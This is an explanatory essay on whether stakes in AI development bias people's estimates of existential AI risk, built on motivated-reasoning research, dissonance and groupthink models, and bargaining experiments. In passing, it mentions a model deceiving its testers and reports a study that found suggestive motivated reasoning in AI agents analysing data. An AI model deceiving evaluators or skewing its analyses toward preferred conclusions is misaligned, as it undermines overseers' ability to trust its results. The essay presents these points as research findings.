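# Do stakes in AI development lower estimates of AI risk? Motivated reasoning and the limits of shared evidence

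## The claim that stakes lower estimates of AI risk

An existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is human extinction, or the permanent collapse or disempowerment of humanity, caused by advanced AI. People in the field informally call the probability someone assigns to this outcome p(doom), and informed people's estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Elon Musk has said around 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced systems, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%.

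The disagreement extends well beyond a few famous people. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% fell between 0% and 70%. By the next round, in December 2024, the median had risen to 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on that round, adds that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2026, a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered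 60–80%, others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

Some of this spread arises because people mean different things by "doom", such as extinction or loss of control over society, and have different deadlines in mind. But the 1,321 researchers all answered an identically worded question, so loose definitions can hardly account for the whole range. No one can check the answers, either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts was to tie them to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks who has put the risk at 10–20%, describes such numbers as gut feeling.

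### Stakes and motivated reasoning

One proposed explanation is that some people judge advanced AI less dangerous because they would gain from it. A stake here is something a person gains or loses depending on whether AI development goes ahead. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, stresses that people do this unconsciously, which separates it from lying.

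The hypothesis is therefore causal. If an engineer with stock options in an AI company puts the risk at 3%, the claim is that she would sincerely have arrived at a higher figure with the same background beliefs and evidence but no options. The lowered estimate can still be high. A stake might move someone from 40% to 20%, and that person would still sound alarmed.

Stakes come in at least three kinds. The most obvious is financial, since a moratorium on AI development would wipe out much of what employees and investors hope to make from a company's shares. Professional stakes include careers, grants and expertise. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, recounts that after a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors because they worried about the effect on the field's development and funding. The third kind is identity, meaning one's standing in a group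 that shares a view. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that people in online disputes about AI use the group labels "doomer" and "accelerationist". A person known among friends as an accelerationist would lose standing with them by saying that the doomers had a point. Money may not be the strongest of the three. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan remarks that economic interest seems to explain poorly who believes what about climate change or the HPV vaccine, which is one reason research on political conflict concentrates on group identity.

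Yampolskiy argues that people whose reputation, funding, stock options and future opportunities depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He compares them with the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were harmless. He also borrows the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that superintelligent machines threaten people's sense of their own worth, which gives even people with no money in AI a reason to dismiss the idea of such machines.

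Yampolskiy applies the diagnosis mainly to sceptics, but people can also have a stake in alarm. A safety researcher's salary may depend on frightened donors, and an author who has publicly predicted extinction would lose face by lowering the estimate to 2%. Harford points out that forecasts win attention and build reputations, sometimes without coming true. It can also be unclear whether a given stake raises or lowers an estimate. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many readers took this for fear marketing, weeks before the company's stock-market flotation. On that reading, the financial stake raised his stated estimate, because a product that might end the world would seem powerful.

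People who want to reach a particular conclusion still need reasons to believe it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for supporting facts without noticing that the search is lopsided, and they give up the conclusion if they can't find enough. Epley and Gilovich (2016), in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, likewise reject the saying that people believe what they want to believe, and argue that wishes affect beliefs by influencing how people reason. How much a wish can change a belief then depends on how much the evidence leaves open. Load tables and past collapses limit what a bridge engineer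 can conclude. Someone estimating p(doom) has no past cases and many respectable arguments on either side, so their wishes can affect the estimate more than they could in almost any other area of engineering.

### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values

Factual disagreements are about what is or will be true, so they include disagreements about forecasts. Evaluative disagreements are about how good or bad outcomes are, or how much risk is acceptable. Arguments about AI often mix the two, but simple arithmetic can separate them.

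Suppose that building an advanced system brings a gain G if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, that the probability of catastrophe is p, and that not building brings neither gain nor loss. The expected value of building is (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive when G is greater than p(G + L), so building is worthwhile, on average, whenever

p < G/(G + L).

Two officials can agree completely about the facts, both putting p at 10%, and still vote differently. One thinks the catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as success would be good (L = 19G). Her threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and building has an expected value of 0.9G − 1.9G = −G, so she votes against it. The other sets L at 4G. His threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and the expected value is 0.9G − 0.4G = +0.5G, so he votes in favour. Experiments on AI systems couldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about how bad the catastrophe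 would be relative to the benefit of success. If two officials instead shared a threshold of 5% but put p at 2% and 10%, their dispute would be purely factual, and better evidence might help.

The threshold depends mostly on the loss ratio. Someone who counts all the generations that extinction would prevent may set L at a thousand times G or more, which puts the threshold below 0.1%. Much of the public reaction to Hubinger's figure was about whether such a risk is acceptable. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about a new technology, but hardly anyone would accept that risk from a plane or a drug, as Axios observed.

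The formula is crude because it assumes that not building is safe and loses the company nothing. A company that expects its rivals to build anyway will dispute this. It is comparing two dangerous futures, and may go ahead with p well above G/(G + L). An executive at such a company can put the risk at 25% and keep building without inconsistency. So can an executive who stands to gain a lot personally, because the gain raises that person's own threshold. Neither case is motivated reasoning, because the rivalry or the stake changes the executive's choice but not their estimate of the risk.

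The motive to lower p arises when someone wants to build AI but their honest estimate is above their threshold. Suppose the official with the 5% threshold has staked her career on a national AI programme and her estimate is 10%. She can abandon the programme, admit that she is running a risk she considers unacceptable, or decide that the catastrophe wouldn't be so bad. She can also look at the arguments again and conclude that p is closer to 4%, which lets her continue without giving anything up, and no measurement will show that she is wrong. Her evaluative commitment to building has then produced a factual belief, and when she debates a colleague who still says 10%, both will sincerely think they are arguing about evidence. A campaigner who wants development stopped has the opposite motive, because he needs p to be above whatever threshold the public will accept. The colleague with the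 20% threshold has no motive to change his estimate, since 10% already permits what he wants. If this effect is real, it should be strongest among people whose honest estimates are slightly on the wrong side of their own thresholds.

People's beliefs about AI are correlated with what they want from it. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how far they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who wanted artificial general intelligence soon averaged 3.4, while those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. Whether an off switch would work is a question of fact, and wanting the technology may have influenced the experts' answers. But the same correlation would appear if the belief came first, because someone with good grounds to think the switch will work has an excellent reason to want the technology soon.

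### Other explanations of the same pattern

The same difficulty affects any link between having a stake and giving a low estimate. Industry staff in Field's survey agreed somewhat more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27), though only about 18 respondents worked in industry. Even if larger samples confirmed the gap, at least four explanations besides motivated reasoning would fit it.

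Selection effects are probably the most important. A selection effect arises here when people's beliefs influence which jobs they take or keep. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to join a company that builds it and more likely to leave. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left in September 2026, accusing them of gambling with people's lives. His departure alone made the remaining staff slightly more optimistic on average without changing anyone's mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, shows how strong such sorting can be. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023, and the paper lists self-selection first among the likely reasons. Sorting can also run in the opposite direction, when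 worried people join a lab to make it safer. Telling selection from motivated reasoning requires following individuals over time. Under selection, the optimists were already optimistic before they were hired, whereas if stakes bias judgment, people's estimates should fall after they acquire a stake and drift back up when they lose it.

Estimates of risk that fall after hiring could still reflect what new employees learn, since they see unreleased models, internal tests and safety work that outsiders only hear about. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical than frontier-lab staff that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself. Inside information could explain that difference, and so could selection. The result also counts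 against the view that insiders play everything down. If information causes the fall in risk estimates, outsiders who get the same access under a confidentiality agreement should move to the insiders' figure. Insiders should also do better on near-term questions that can be checked, such as what next year's models will be able to do. Employees with shares but no technical access should give estimates similar to the general public's, whereas motivated reasoning implies that they would be optimistic too.

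Different starting points are harder to rule out. Kahan illustrates the problem with invented subjects who read the same study on climate change and all give it the same, correct weight. Daphne starts at 33% and rises to 60%, crossing to the other side of the question, while Rita starts at 1% and rises to 3%. Someone who counted believers afterwards would see the two camps move apart and might suspect bias, though neither woman reasoned badly. Similarly, a person who has learned to distrust company safety reports will give them less weight than an admirer does, even if neither wants a particular conclusion. Kunda recounts that critics of motivated reasoning made this objection in the 1970s, arguing that every supposed case could be explained by what people already believed. Kahan addresses it by holding the evidence fixed and varying only what the person stands to gain from the conclusion.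 Prior beliefs and trust stay the same, so if the weight given to the evidence changes, the stake changed it. A formal test for biased updating also uses that weight and ignores where people end up.

Finally, people may not say what they think. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Coxon as saying that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press, while "I hear the same people express fear privately". He has also said that OpenAI and Anthropic play down the potential power of what they are building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is one former employee's account, and others suspect the opposite, that companies exaggerate the danger as marketing. On either account the public estimate is a tactic, and the speaker's actual belief may be unbiased.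 Anonymous surveys, leaked messages and choices that cost the speaker money can help distinguish this from motivated reasoning, because a motivated reasoner believes her low estimate and gives the same one in private.

### Why a motive does not refute a belief

Even clear evidence that stakes lower estimates of AI risk would not show how large the risk is. Whether an off switch works depends on the machine, and an engineer whose stock options lead her to believe in it may still be right. The tobacco companies were wrong because smoking causes cancer, which researchers established by studying smokers. The companies' motives helped explain why they kept denying it. Kahan says of disputed empirical questions in general that "Values cannot supply the answers; only evidence can", and this applies to an opponent's values as well as one's own.

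A stake does affect how much weight a person's word deserves. If a chief executive would call a system safe whether or not it was, the assurance is evidence of neither safety nor danger, and a listener should leave her estimate unchanged. But anyone can check the steps of an argument, regardless of who put it forward. Motives are also easy to allege. Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.99%, has a career in AI safety, so a sceptic can accuse him of motivated reasoning in turn, and neither will have learned anything about AI. There is no neutral party to appeal to, either. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, but he thinks they are probably echoing their training data, including published polls.

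### Why it matters between rivals

Coxon describes a different obstacle to slowing down at each of the two companies he worked for. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the stakes but feel caught in a race to get there first. At OpenAI, many "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Verification, meaning inspections or monitoring that show what a rival is doing, could in principle help with the first obstacle, because a company or state that would stop if it were sure the others had stopped needs little more than that assurance.

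It does much less about the second. Suppose two states both have a threshold of 10%, but one believes that p is 20% and the other believes it is 3%. The second state would rather build even with perfect proof that its rival has stopped, so its government sees only losses in an agreement to pause. It will join only if somebody changes its estimate or offers it something else in return. Sharing test results may close the gap between the estimates if it comes from missing information. But if the 3% partly reflects what that state hopes to gain from AI, its experts may find the same results reassuring.

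## Theories of how stakes could change beliefs about danger

If an expert's hope of gain leads her to find alarming test results reassuring, that hope must affect her reasoning at some point between reading the results and stating a probability. Psychologists have looked for this effect in how people search for reasons. Economists have asked when a comforting belief is worth having, given the bad decisions it leads to later. Their theories make different predictions about who will underestimate a danger, and when.

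### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Kunda and two colleagues tested whether a directional goal makes people search their memories selectively. They led some subjects to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was, then asked for personal memories. Subjects who wanted to be introverts recalled more introverted memories, and in a companion study they recalled them faster. But the effect on self-image was limited. Extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait the experimenters had praised. In another experiment, people who had just endorsed a law limiting free speech opposed it less than a control group did, but they still opposed it. Kunda concludes that people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits".

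On this account, an engineer with shares in an AI company would more readily remember past technology scares that came to nothing than times when her own models did something unexpected. She wouldn't be inventing anything, but her estimate of the danger would depend on which memories came to mind.

People tend to rate themselves above average, and they do it more for ambiguous traits such as sensitivity than for well-defined ones. The tendency shrinks when an experimenter supplies a specific definition of the trait. These experiments tested people's views of themselves, so applying them to technology is an extrapolation, but they suggest that stakes distort estimates most where a risk is vague and untested. People with and without stakes should therefore differ widely on the probability of an AI catastrophe by some unspecified date, but only slightly on the length of task that next year's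 models will complete. Writing a precise definition and a deadline into the question should narrow the gap. *Wishful Thinking* describes a similar limit in an economic model where people tilt their beliefs towards outcomes they would enjoy, but face a penalty that grows as those beliefs depart further from the evidence. Vague questions leave just as much room for people whose standing depends on alarm to overestimate the risk.

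Wanting to be right reduces bias only under some conditions. Subjects who expected to justify their judgments to other people relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. This finding suggests that asking experts to explain their judgments after they have read a safety report would be too late. Kunda adds that wanting to be right reduces bias only in people who have a better method available and recognise it as better, and nobody has an established method for estimating p(doom).

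### Choosing a belief after choosing a job

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens asked whether a sensible person would ever choose to be wrong about a danger. They drew on cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. In their example, a worker takes a job in a hazardous industry because it pays more, as FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) recounts. No protective equipment exists yet. Working in fear is unpleasant, and so is suspecting that she chose foolishly, so she comes to believe the job is safe, although she has learned nothing new about it. When good safety equipment later comes on the market, she declines to buy it because she no longer thinks she needs it.

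An invented example shows why self-deception might be a reasonable choice. Suppose an unprotected worker has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost her $100,000, and equipment that costs $2,000 removes the risk. A worker who still believes in the danger buys the equipment and is on average $8,000 better off than one who has talked herself out of believing in it. If the years of fear before the equipment arrived would have been worse for her than losing $8,000, self-deception was the better choice, even if she foresaw all of this. Econlib, an economics website, describes the people in the model as fully rational agents who deliberately choose to be irrational. The example also shows why Akerlof and Dickens saw a case for safety laws. A worker required by law to use the equipment pays $2,000, avoids the accident and keeps her peace of mind.

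For someone at an AI company, the counterpart to safety equipment could be outside inspection or a pause in development. An employee who calmed her fears when neither was available would see little point in either if it were offered later.

Yuzhao Yang (2025), in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, works through a similar case. A worker thinks it equally likely that a chemical at a plant is safe or poisonous. Working there is worth 2 to him if it is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, so −1 on average. During a recession his only alternative is worth −4, and he takes the job. When the economy recovers the alternative is worth 0, and on his original beliefs he should leave. But he has spent the recession handling the chemical and wanting not to be afraid of it. If p is his probability that it is poisonous, staying is worth

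2(1 − p) − 4p = 2 − 6p,

which is positive once p is below 1/3. A drift from 50% to 30% is enough to keep him at the plant. His decision to take the job was correct, so the drift doesn't require a past mistake. How far he drifts depends on how strongly he wants to feel good about his choice, weighed against a reluctance to change his mind without new information.

Yuzhao Yang also finds that poor information can leave such a person worse off, because it provokes the discomfort without settling the question. Good information reduces the discomfort and improves the next decision. Ambiguous safety tests could therefore produce more rationalisation than no tests at all.

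According to Kunda, dissonance arises only when people freely choose to do something whose bad consequences they could foresee, because only such a choice threatens their view of themselves as decent and intelligent. If so, a researcher who turned down other offers to join an AI lab should lower their estimate of AI risk more than one whose small company the lab bought, even if their shares are worth the same.

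A choice can also create the stake. *Priors and Desires* models beliefs as depending on payoffs, and gives the example of a picnic. The weather matters only to someone who has decided to go, so only that person has a reason to become more hopeful about it. In the same way, a mild optimist about AI is more likely to join a lab, and joining gives her a reason to become more optimistic. The selection effect and motivated reasoning would then affect the same person, one after the other.

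Workers in dangerous jobs do not generally deny the danger. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which 24% of those in the safest industries, such as women's outerwear, called their jobs dangerous, and the share rose with an industry's injury rate. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, cite a similar finding and add that workers who perceived risks received extra pay for them. But a logger can know that logging is more dangerous than sewing and still underestimate his own chance of injury. Seabury, Reville and colleagues (2005), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?*, review studies in which construction workers and railway shunters underestimated the risks of their routine tasks and overestimated those of rare or notorious ones. They attribute this to habit, because people stop noticing a danger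 they face every day. Habit would lower risk estimates even among workers with no motive to believe their jobs are safe, and a long run of uneventful days at an AI lab might do the same. The evidence is consistent with a modest version of Akerlof and Dickens's proposal, but it does not show that motive is the cause.

### When denial spreads through a group

Their worker deceives herself alone. The economist Roland Bénabou, in *Groupthink* (2013), asks when one person's denial makes denial more attractive to everyone else.

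In his model, each member of a group decides whether to keep working on a joint project. They all see the same news about it, good or bad, and each can accept bad news or explain it away. Each also feels hope or dread about what will happen later. Nobody has private information, so nobody learns anything by watching the others.

Bénabou shows that whether denial spreads through a group depends on whether each person's denial hurts the others. Bank staff who keep issuing ordinary mortgages through a mild recession are a little too optimistic, but their work still benefits the bank. Partly because of that work, a colleague who looks at the bad news finds that it isn't so bad, which makes it easier for her to be realistic. If the staff are instead accumulating toxic assets, a realist has to face both the bad news and the harm her colleagues are about to do to her. The more of them look away,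 the more tempting it is for her to look away too, a pattern Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

A simple numerical example shows the switch. When everyone works on the project, each member gains 1 if it is sound and loses 1 if it is not. A fifth of that gain or loss comes from her own work and the rest from everyone else's. The effort of working takes 0.1 off her payoff, and her hope or dread counts for a quarter of the outcome she expects. Everyone starts out thinking good news is 80% likely, and then bad news arrives.

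If her colleagues acknowledge the danger, they stop work. She gets 0 if she acknowledges it too. If she denies it, she loses 0.1 through effort and 0.2 through her own work but gains 0.25 from hope, for a total of −0.05, so she is better off acknowledging it.

If her colleagues are in denial, they carry on and she loses 0.8 whatever she does. Facing the news adds dread worth −0.2, for a total of −1. If she joins in the denial, her losses and effort come to 1.1, but she gains hope worth 0.15. The hope is worth only that much because she knows she tends to dismiss bad news and so can't fully trust her own optimism. Her total is −0.95, so denial is now slightly better. With the same evidence and temperament, she faces the news or denies it depending on what her colleagues do.

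Write G for the gain if the project is sound, L for the loss if it isn't, q for the prior probability of good news, and d for the share of each member's outcome that depends on the others. Both shared realism and shared denial can sustain themselves, for people with a middling sensitivity to hope and dread, when

(1 − q)(G + L) < dL.

The left side represents the ordinary temptation to deny bad news, and the right side represents the damage done by other people's denial. In the example, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 is less than 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

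Companies or states racing to build advanced AI would easily meet this condition if a catastrophe would hit all of them. They would have started only if building looked worthwhile on their original beliefs, so qG was greater than (1 − q)L. Rearranged, this gives (1 − q)(G + L) < G, so the condition is certain to hold whenever dL is at least as large as G. For two equal rivals, d is one half, so the condition holds if a catastrophe would be at least twice as bad as success would be good. Most people who worry about extinction would say it is far more than twice as bad.

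Two things could still stop denial from spreading between companies. A disaster might ruin only the careless company and send its customers to a rival, which would then gain from the other's denial and could accept the bad news more easily. More importantly, Bénabou assumes that anyone who accepts the bad news stops building. A company that expects its competitors to build regardless may see the danger and build anyway, which is roughly how Coxon describes Anthropic. If all the competitors are like that, their beliefs don't affect what they do, so one company's denial gives the others no extra reason to deny the danger. Each company's own denial also does it less harm, since it would have built either way. Denial should therefore spread between rivals mainly where leaders who believed in the danger would slow down.

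The conditions are easier to meet inside a single company. According to Bénabou, the ventures most prone to collective denial involve new and complex technologies that usually pay well but carry a small chance of disaster, and are run by people who can't easily leave because their skills, pensions or reputations are tied up in them. Employees' thinking depends most on how the people with the most power over their future treat bad news, so realism or denial spreads from the top down. An organisation has a reason to protect dissenters in advance, because once bad news comes, everyone may prefer to silence whoever brings it.

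### Loyalty as the stake

Most people with opinions about AI have no say over what any lab does. Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition, which he developed for conflicts over climate change and guns, is about people in this position. It holds that people adopt the factual beliefs that mark them as loyal members of their group. This explains how cultural cognition could arise, the broader pattern in which people's values about how society should be ordered shape their beliefs about factual risks.

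Kahan compares what a person gains by being right about a risk with what she loses by disagreeing with her peers. Suppose that being right about AI would change how a woman votes, that her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding national policy, and that the right policy would spare her a loss she values at $10 million. Being right is then worth about a dollar to her. If her friends and colleagues treat the opposite view as a sign of belonging, she could lose invitations, trust or a job by dissenting, so she is better off believing what they believe. Everyone in her position can reason equally well in their own interest and still leave the country badly wrong about the risk, because an accurate vote would also benefit millions of other people, while the social losses fall only on the dissenter.

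The theory doesn't require her to notice any of this. Kahan and his colleagues have run experiments to test it, and other researchers dispute what the results show. Education may not prevent the bias. In Discover, Kahan says that goals can influence slow, deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like where it leads. Being clever may only make an accelerationist better at finding faults in a doomer's argument, and vice versa.

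The theory predicts no effect where views on AI don't mark people as insiders or outsiders. The effect should also be weakest among the few people whose judgment changes what happens. A chief executive deciding whether to train a larger model can't assume that an error will have almost no consequences, although the motives that Akerlof and Dickens described are stronger for her.

### A test for biased updating

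All these theories imply that someone with a stake will give unwelcome evidence too little weight. Probability theory provides a standard for the correct weight. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

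Suppose five independent pieces of evidence are each four times as probable if advanced AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Together they multiply a reader's odds of catastrophe by 4⁵, or 1,024. An honest reader who starts at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) ends at about 91% (odds of about 10 to 1), and one who starts at 20% ends at about 99.6%.

A simple model of a biased reader raises each unwelcome likelihood ratio to a power w between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the reader is honest, and at w = 0 she ignores that evidence. With w = 0.2, each ratio of 4 shrinks to about 1.32, and the five together multiply her odds by only 4, taking her from 1% to about 4%. Kovach (2015) builds a related model, in which people give extra weight to the possibilities that would make their past actions pay off. Two studies that Bénabou reviews support a w below 1. In them, people learning how they ranked on intelligence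 responded too little to bad news and came closer to Bayes' rule with good news. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random, so it seems to depend on people caring about the answer.

A single survey can't detect w, because an honest reader who started at about 1 in 25,000 would also reach 4% after the same five pieces of evidence. A sixth piece with a likelihood ratio of 4 would separate the two readers, moving the honest one to about 14% and the biased one to about 5%. Given estimates from before and after a piece of evidence, w is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old odds, divided by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The researcher also needs to see how the person treats welcome evidence, because someone who underreacts to everything is slow to change her mind, which isn't motivated reasoning.

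For AI, the harder problem is that people disagree about how much a given result should change estimates of danger. If a model deceives its testers in an experiment, one expert may see strong evidence of danger and another may see proof that the testing works.

Distrust of the source can look the same as bias. Imagine a safety test that raises an alarm 80% of the time if a model is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe, a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader with no stake thinks there is a 63% chance that the organisation running the test would have announced an alarm whatever it found. For her, the probability of an announcement is about 93% if the model is dangerous and 70% if it is safe. The ratio is 1.32, the same as for the biased reader with w = 0.2. Even five alarms in a row from the same organisation have a combined ratio of only about 1.2, because she would expect an unbroken run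 of alarms from an organisation that always raises them.

Eddie Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, points out that distrust of evidence can follow from an honest prior. Someone with good reason to think American elections are clean will be more suspicious of a report of fraud than someone without that confidence. Since honest and motivated reasoners can reach the same conclusion, Yang looks for motivated reasoning in how they reach it. A motivated analyst keeps searching when a result is unwelcome and changes her mind about which statistical method is correct depending on the answer it gives.

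Yang tested four AI agents for motivated reasoning in 1,800 runs. The agents analysed identical data under different labels. For example, the same invented medical records were labelled as showing the effects of vaccination in some runs and of alcohol in others. The agents' conclusions leaned towards their prior beliefs. Even with a record of the commands each agent had run, Yang found only suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, clearest in the medical task. Researchers have no such record of how a human expert arrived at a p(doom). But they can hold the evidence fixed and assign the stakes at random, so that differences in prior belief and trust aren't mistaken for bias.

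## Experiments that assign people a financial interest or a side

Lawyers' predictions about their own cases tend to favour their clients. Spamann (2024) notes that this is weak evidence of how working for a client affects a lawyer's judgment, because lawyers choose which side to work for. The same selection effect makes it hard to interpret comparisons between AI companies' staff and outsiders.

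Experimenters assign people to sides at random, so neither selection nor different starting points can explain a systematic difference between the groups. If everyone also reads the same documents, inside information can't explain it either. People might still say what suits their side without believing it, so the better experiments ask for opinions in private and pay for correct answers.

### One case file, two sides

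The best-known of these experiments use a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony and told them that a judge had ruled on the same material. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the procedure. Before negotiating, each student named a fair settlement and predicted the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, exchanging sealed bids every five minutes. Each failed round cost both students $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money.

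In this series of experiments, plaintiffs' predictions averaged almost twice those of defendants, and pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle. A combative person might both exaggerate his case and refuse to compromise, so the 1995 experiment tested whether biased predictions themselves make negotiations fail. Some students learned their role before reading the file, and others learned it only after reading the file and making their predictions. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Once the researchers controlled for the gap between the two predictions, the timing of the role made no further difference. The hypothesis behind the design was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an honest estimate they have already made. Other researchers replicated the experiment in 2019, according to Spamann.

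Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same file to 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class. All of them knew their role before reading the file. In the 26 control pairs, the plaintiff predicted an award that was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's prediction, a gap of about 70% of the judge's actual award, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The other 23 pairs first read a short note warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, then listed the weaknesses in theirs. Their average gap was $4,676, and 4% failed to settle.

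The second figure is imprecise because there were so few pairs. Its standard error is $6,091, so the true gap could be zero or about $16,000. The students also read in the note that judges' rulings are often worse than disputants expect, which may have led some to moderate their predictions. However, when the same researchers had previously only told disputants about the bias, neither the predictions nor the settlement rate changed. The students expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case seems to have an effect that a warning does not, which fits the conclusion in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

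Having a side also affects what people consider fair. Babcock and colleagues describe an older study in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. Subjects who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair pay for the ten hours, while those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker thought $30.29 was. The two groups disagreed only about fairness, not about any fact. In the lawsuit, the students had to judge both what the judge awarded and what would be fair, and having a side could affect both judgments. An AI executive's stake could likewise lower her estimate of the risk and raise the level of risk she finds acceptable. She and her critics would then disagree about both facts and values because of the same stake.

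### When the adviser learns of the commission

The timing of a financial interest matters much as the timing of a role does. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client, for a commission that depended on their choice. Some advisers learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only after they had privately done so. Those who knew beforehand gave biased advice more often.

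An adviser who has already decided that investment A is better knows she is misleading the client if she recommends B for the commission, whereas one who knows about the commission from the beginning can find something to like about B and recommend it in good conscience. The experiments support this account, since learning of the commission early changed what advisers believed about the investments and which one they preferred. The bias persisted even when advisers had only minimal excuses for choosing the investment that paid them, and Gneezy and colleagues eliminated it only by removing every justification.

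That last result supports Kunda's view that people need reasons for a conclusion they want. It also distinguishes self-deception from ordinary dishonesty, because an adviser who was simply willing to cheat would take the commission regardless of whether she had an excuse or when she learned about the commission.

### Paying people to be right

If partisans exaggerate knowingly, they should stop when they are asked in private and paid for accuracy. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this with 112 people in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each advised by an agent. All four read the same information. After giving their clients a valuation, the agents gave the experimenter a second one, which neither client would see. The instructions asked the agents to be as impartial as they could in this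 second valuation. They earned $3 if it came within $3 million of the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million.

The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' valuation. Agents on both sides admitted to some bias when asked, but they greatly underestimated it and so couldn't correct for it.

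The agents' pay seemed to matter less than their side. Some received a flat $9, some received a smaller sum plus a share of their client's result, and some depended on future business that the client could choose to give them. Private valuations did not differ significantly between these schemes, but with 56 agents spread over two roles and three schemes, each group had only about nine people, so the study could have detected only a large effect. Still, the flat-fee agents had nothing to gain from a high or low price, and their valuations favoured their clients anyway.

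In a second experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat $9. Some agents chatted with their clients beforehand and some never met them. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million in private, against $11.3 million for the buyers' agents, and getting to know the client made no significant difference. Agents could also bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Of all the agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

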